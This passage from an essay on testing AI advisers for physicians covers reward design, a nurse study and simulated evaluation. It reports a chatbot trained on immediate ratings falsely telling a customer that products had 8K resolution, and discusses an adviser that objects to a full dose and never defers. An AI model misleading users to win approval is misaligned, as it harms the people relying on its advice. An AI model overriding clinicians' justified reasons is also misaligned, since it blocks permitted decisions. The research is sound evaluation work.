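| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
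| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so a survey at the end of the conversation would not have shown the difference between them. People who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did.

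Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even if the simulation is imperfect, as long as the adviser's words can affect the simulation only through what the customer does. The adviser then can't earn a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. However, the shop had a list of every product's true features, and nobody has such a list for a patient. If a hospital simulated bleeds from the AI's own 12 percent estimate, the AI would gain nothing by exaggerating. But any error in the estimate would carry over into the reward, so the physician who knows about the unrecorded clot would appear to have made a mistake.

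Using real outcomes avoids this problem but requires a lot of data. By the AI's figures, 88 of 100 patients on the full dose have no serious bleed, so one patient's result is weak evidence about the dose. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 130 patients on each dose to detect a difference between serious bleeding rates of 12 and 3 percent. Comparing two wordings of the advice would take far more patients. If a better wording changes one order in ten from the full dose to the reduced dose, it lowers the rate only from 12 to 11.1 percent. Detecting that would take about 20,000 patients for each wording, or 40,000 in total, roughly four times as many as in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

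Some outcomes also appear late or not at all. A clot may form months after the patient leaves the hospital, and nobody learns what would have happened on the other dose. If physicians keep the full dose mainly for patients who have had clots before, those patients will differ from the ones whose physicians followed the advice, so comparing the two groups in ordinary records may give a wrong estimate of the message's effect. Randomly assigning the wording would remove this bias, but it would not solve the problem of scale.

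One compromise is to base the AI's reward on the expected harm of an order, using estimates that researchers have checked against past patients. This is far less noisy than basing it on whether each patient bleeds. To avoid penalising justified overrides, the developer would need to ask physicians for their reasons. If a physician reports something that isn't in the record, the developer could leave the case out or have other clinicians judge it with the new information.

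### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

A developer can't tell from an adviser's accuracy alone how well people will decide with it, no matter how the adviser was trained. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, in a study they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Participants each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they had no AI help, a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, annotations pointing out relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations. The prediction was good in some cases, mediocre in some and badly misleading in others.

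The researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when given the most accurate predictions, and 96 to 120 percent worse when given the most misleading ones. A fall of 100 percent presumably means that they were no more concerned about emergencies than about other cases, and a larger fall that they were less concerned about emergencies than about other cases.

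The nurses could often judge these cases well without help, and they found some cases easy that the algorithm had trouble with. Even so, they didn't reliably catch its errors. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the algorithm's prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed the effect of the annotations even when the underlying data didn't support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

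This AI may still do more good than harm in practice. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, the average effect, using the middle of each range, would be positive once more than about 64 percent were good. Real predictions are mostly less extreme, and the researchers chose cases to cover the whole range of predictions. Most participants were students, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience.

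Morey and colleagues conclude that hospitals should test people and algorithms together, and should look separately at cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. They call this method Joint Activity Testing. In a single average, many small improvements could hide a rare failure that kills patients. They also warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, since no test finds them all. They would rather help staff recognise failures and recover from them. AI Frontiers acknowledges that such tests are slow and expensive compared with automated tests of the AI alone, and a hospital would have to repeat them whenever a new version of the AI behaved differently.

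### A test for advice to experts

The nurse study varied how good the AI was, but everyone saw the same information about each patient. A test for an adviser that may have to defer to experts should also vary what the expert knows and how the adviser words its message. For the anticoagulant advice, it could include cases like these:

| What is in the record | What only the physician knows | Best order | What the AI should do |
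|---|---|---|---|
| Failing kidneys, full dose ordered | Nothing relevant | Reduced dose | Recommend the reduced dose and give both risks |
| Failing kidneys, full dose ordered | An old lung clot | Full dose | Give both risks, then accept her reason |
| A kidney test from three weeks ago | A normal result this morning | Full dose | Say that its estimate depends on the old test |
| Normal kidneys, but the AI misreads the result | Nothing relevant | Full dose | Show the result it used, so she can catch the error |
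| Failing kidneys, reduced dose already ordered | Nothing relevant | Reduced dose | Stay silent |

The second case tests whether the AI can defer, and the last tests whether it can avoid interrupting needlessly. Without such cases, an AI that always objected to the full dose and never gave way would look better than it is.

For each case, the researchers would randomly assign the wording of the AI's message. They might compare a bare recommendation, the two risks with the reason for doubt, a vague hedge, and no message. Physicians could learn the private information from an actor playing the patient, who mentions the old clot only if asked. This would also test whether the AI's message prompts physicians to ask or makes them stop asking questions too soon.

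Some physicians should decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can use the two reliance measures to score how often these physicians adopt correct advice and resist wrong advice. Writing down a first answer may make people more attached to it, so another group should see the advice from the start, as they would at work. A third group should reconsider their first answer without advice, because a second look may improve decisions by itself.

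The researchers should also record the final orders and estimate the harm they would cause, since a wording can do well on one measure and badly on another. Which wording does better can also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that when the AI is right, physicians decide correctly 95 percent of the time with a confident wording and 85 percent with a cautious one. When it is wrong, they decide correctly 50 percent of the time with the confident wording and 70 percent with the cautious one. In a test where the AI is wrong in half the cases, the cautious wording leads to more correct decisions, 77.5 percent compared with 72.5. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time in practice, the confident wording leads to more, 90.5 percent compared with 83.5.

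The ranking could reverse again once harm is counted. Per hundred decisions in practice, the confident wording prevents nine errors in which physicians resist good advice but causes two in which they follow bad advice. If following bad advice does more than 4.5 times as much harm per error as resisting good advice, the cautious wording is better. A test therefore has to report results for right and wrong advice separately, then weight them by how common and how harmful each error is.

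Including many AI failures makes a test more informative but may change how people behave. A physician who catches the AI in three mistakes in an hour will probably start checking everything, whereas in a hospital she might go weeks without noticing one. Researchers could spread the failures over a longer period of use, but the test would take longer. A single session also can't measure how physicians react once they have learned the AI's habits, such as a tendency to exaggerate.

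### Simulated patients and simulated physicians

Recent medical projects use simulation heavily, but mostly to simulate patients. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), a model learned to interview simulated patients who revealed important facts only if it built rapport and asked the right questions. In tests on 127 scenarios, its clinical score before penalties nearly doubled. *ResidencyRL* (2026) also trained a model with simulated patients. Clinicians who compared it with an untrained version preferred it on every measure except factual accuracy, where 77.3 percent of ratings were ties.

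In both projects the AI takes the clinician's role, so it learns to gather information, not to advise a physician who makes the decision. The clinicians' preference in *ResidencyRL* is also a form of approval. It may well reflect better interviewing, but it can't show that a physician who read the model's advice would treat a patient better.

The closest work on simulated readers is outside medicine. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) scores science news by how much people learn from it. Its simulated readers answer questions from background knowledge, read the article, write a short note of what they remember, and answer the questions again using only the note. The researchers gave these readers different personas based on groups of real participants, and adjusted them until the spread of their results matched the humans'. They don't intend the simulation to replace tests on people.

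Developers could build simulated physicians in a similar way, with different specialties, levels of experience and private information. They could test thousands of versions of a message on these simulated physicians overnight and discard those that mislead nearly all of them. The tests could also reveal rare combinations of facts in which the AI doesn't give way to a good reason. The simulated physicians don't need to be very realistic for this purpose, because researchers can use real physicians to check any problems the tests reveal.

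A simulation that matches physicians on average may still be wrong about a new message. Suppose real and simulated physicians both accept 64 percent of correct advice, but the real ones respond to the citations and the simulated ones to the length of the message. Making the advice longer would then improve results in the simulation but not in the hospital. A simulated physician built from the same language model as the adviser is especially risky, because the same mistaken arguments will tend to persuade both. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues deleted the answers in their game partly because earlier research had found that language models prefer their own outputs.

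The psychiatric study reaches the stricter conclusion that simulated evaluation can rank and stress-test models, but can't measure how large the differences between them are or identify the scenarios in which one is better. A hospital needs both kinds of information to decide whether an adviser is worth its interruptions. A simulation also can't easily reproduce the hurry, tiredness or worry about a lawsuit that affects a real physician's decision, or what she has noticed about a patient but never written down.

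Some benchmarks now check how much their results depend on the simulation. *KlinikeBench* (2026), in which the AI acts as the clinician and questions simulated patients, compares how eight models rank when the researchers change the patient simulator or the model that judges the results. Thirty clinicians also rated the virtual patients' conversations alongside real ones. These checks make the scores a more credible measure of the AI's own clinical work. But like the psychiatric study and *ResidencyRL*, *KlinikeBench* doesn't score the decision of a physician who has read the AI's advice. An AI could do very well on all three and still word its advice in a way that leads physicians to ignore correct advice or follow wrong advice.
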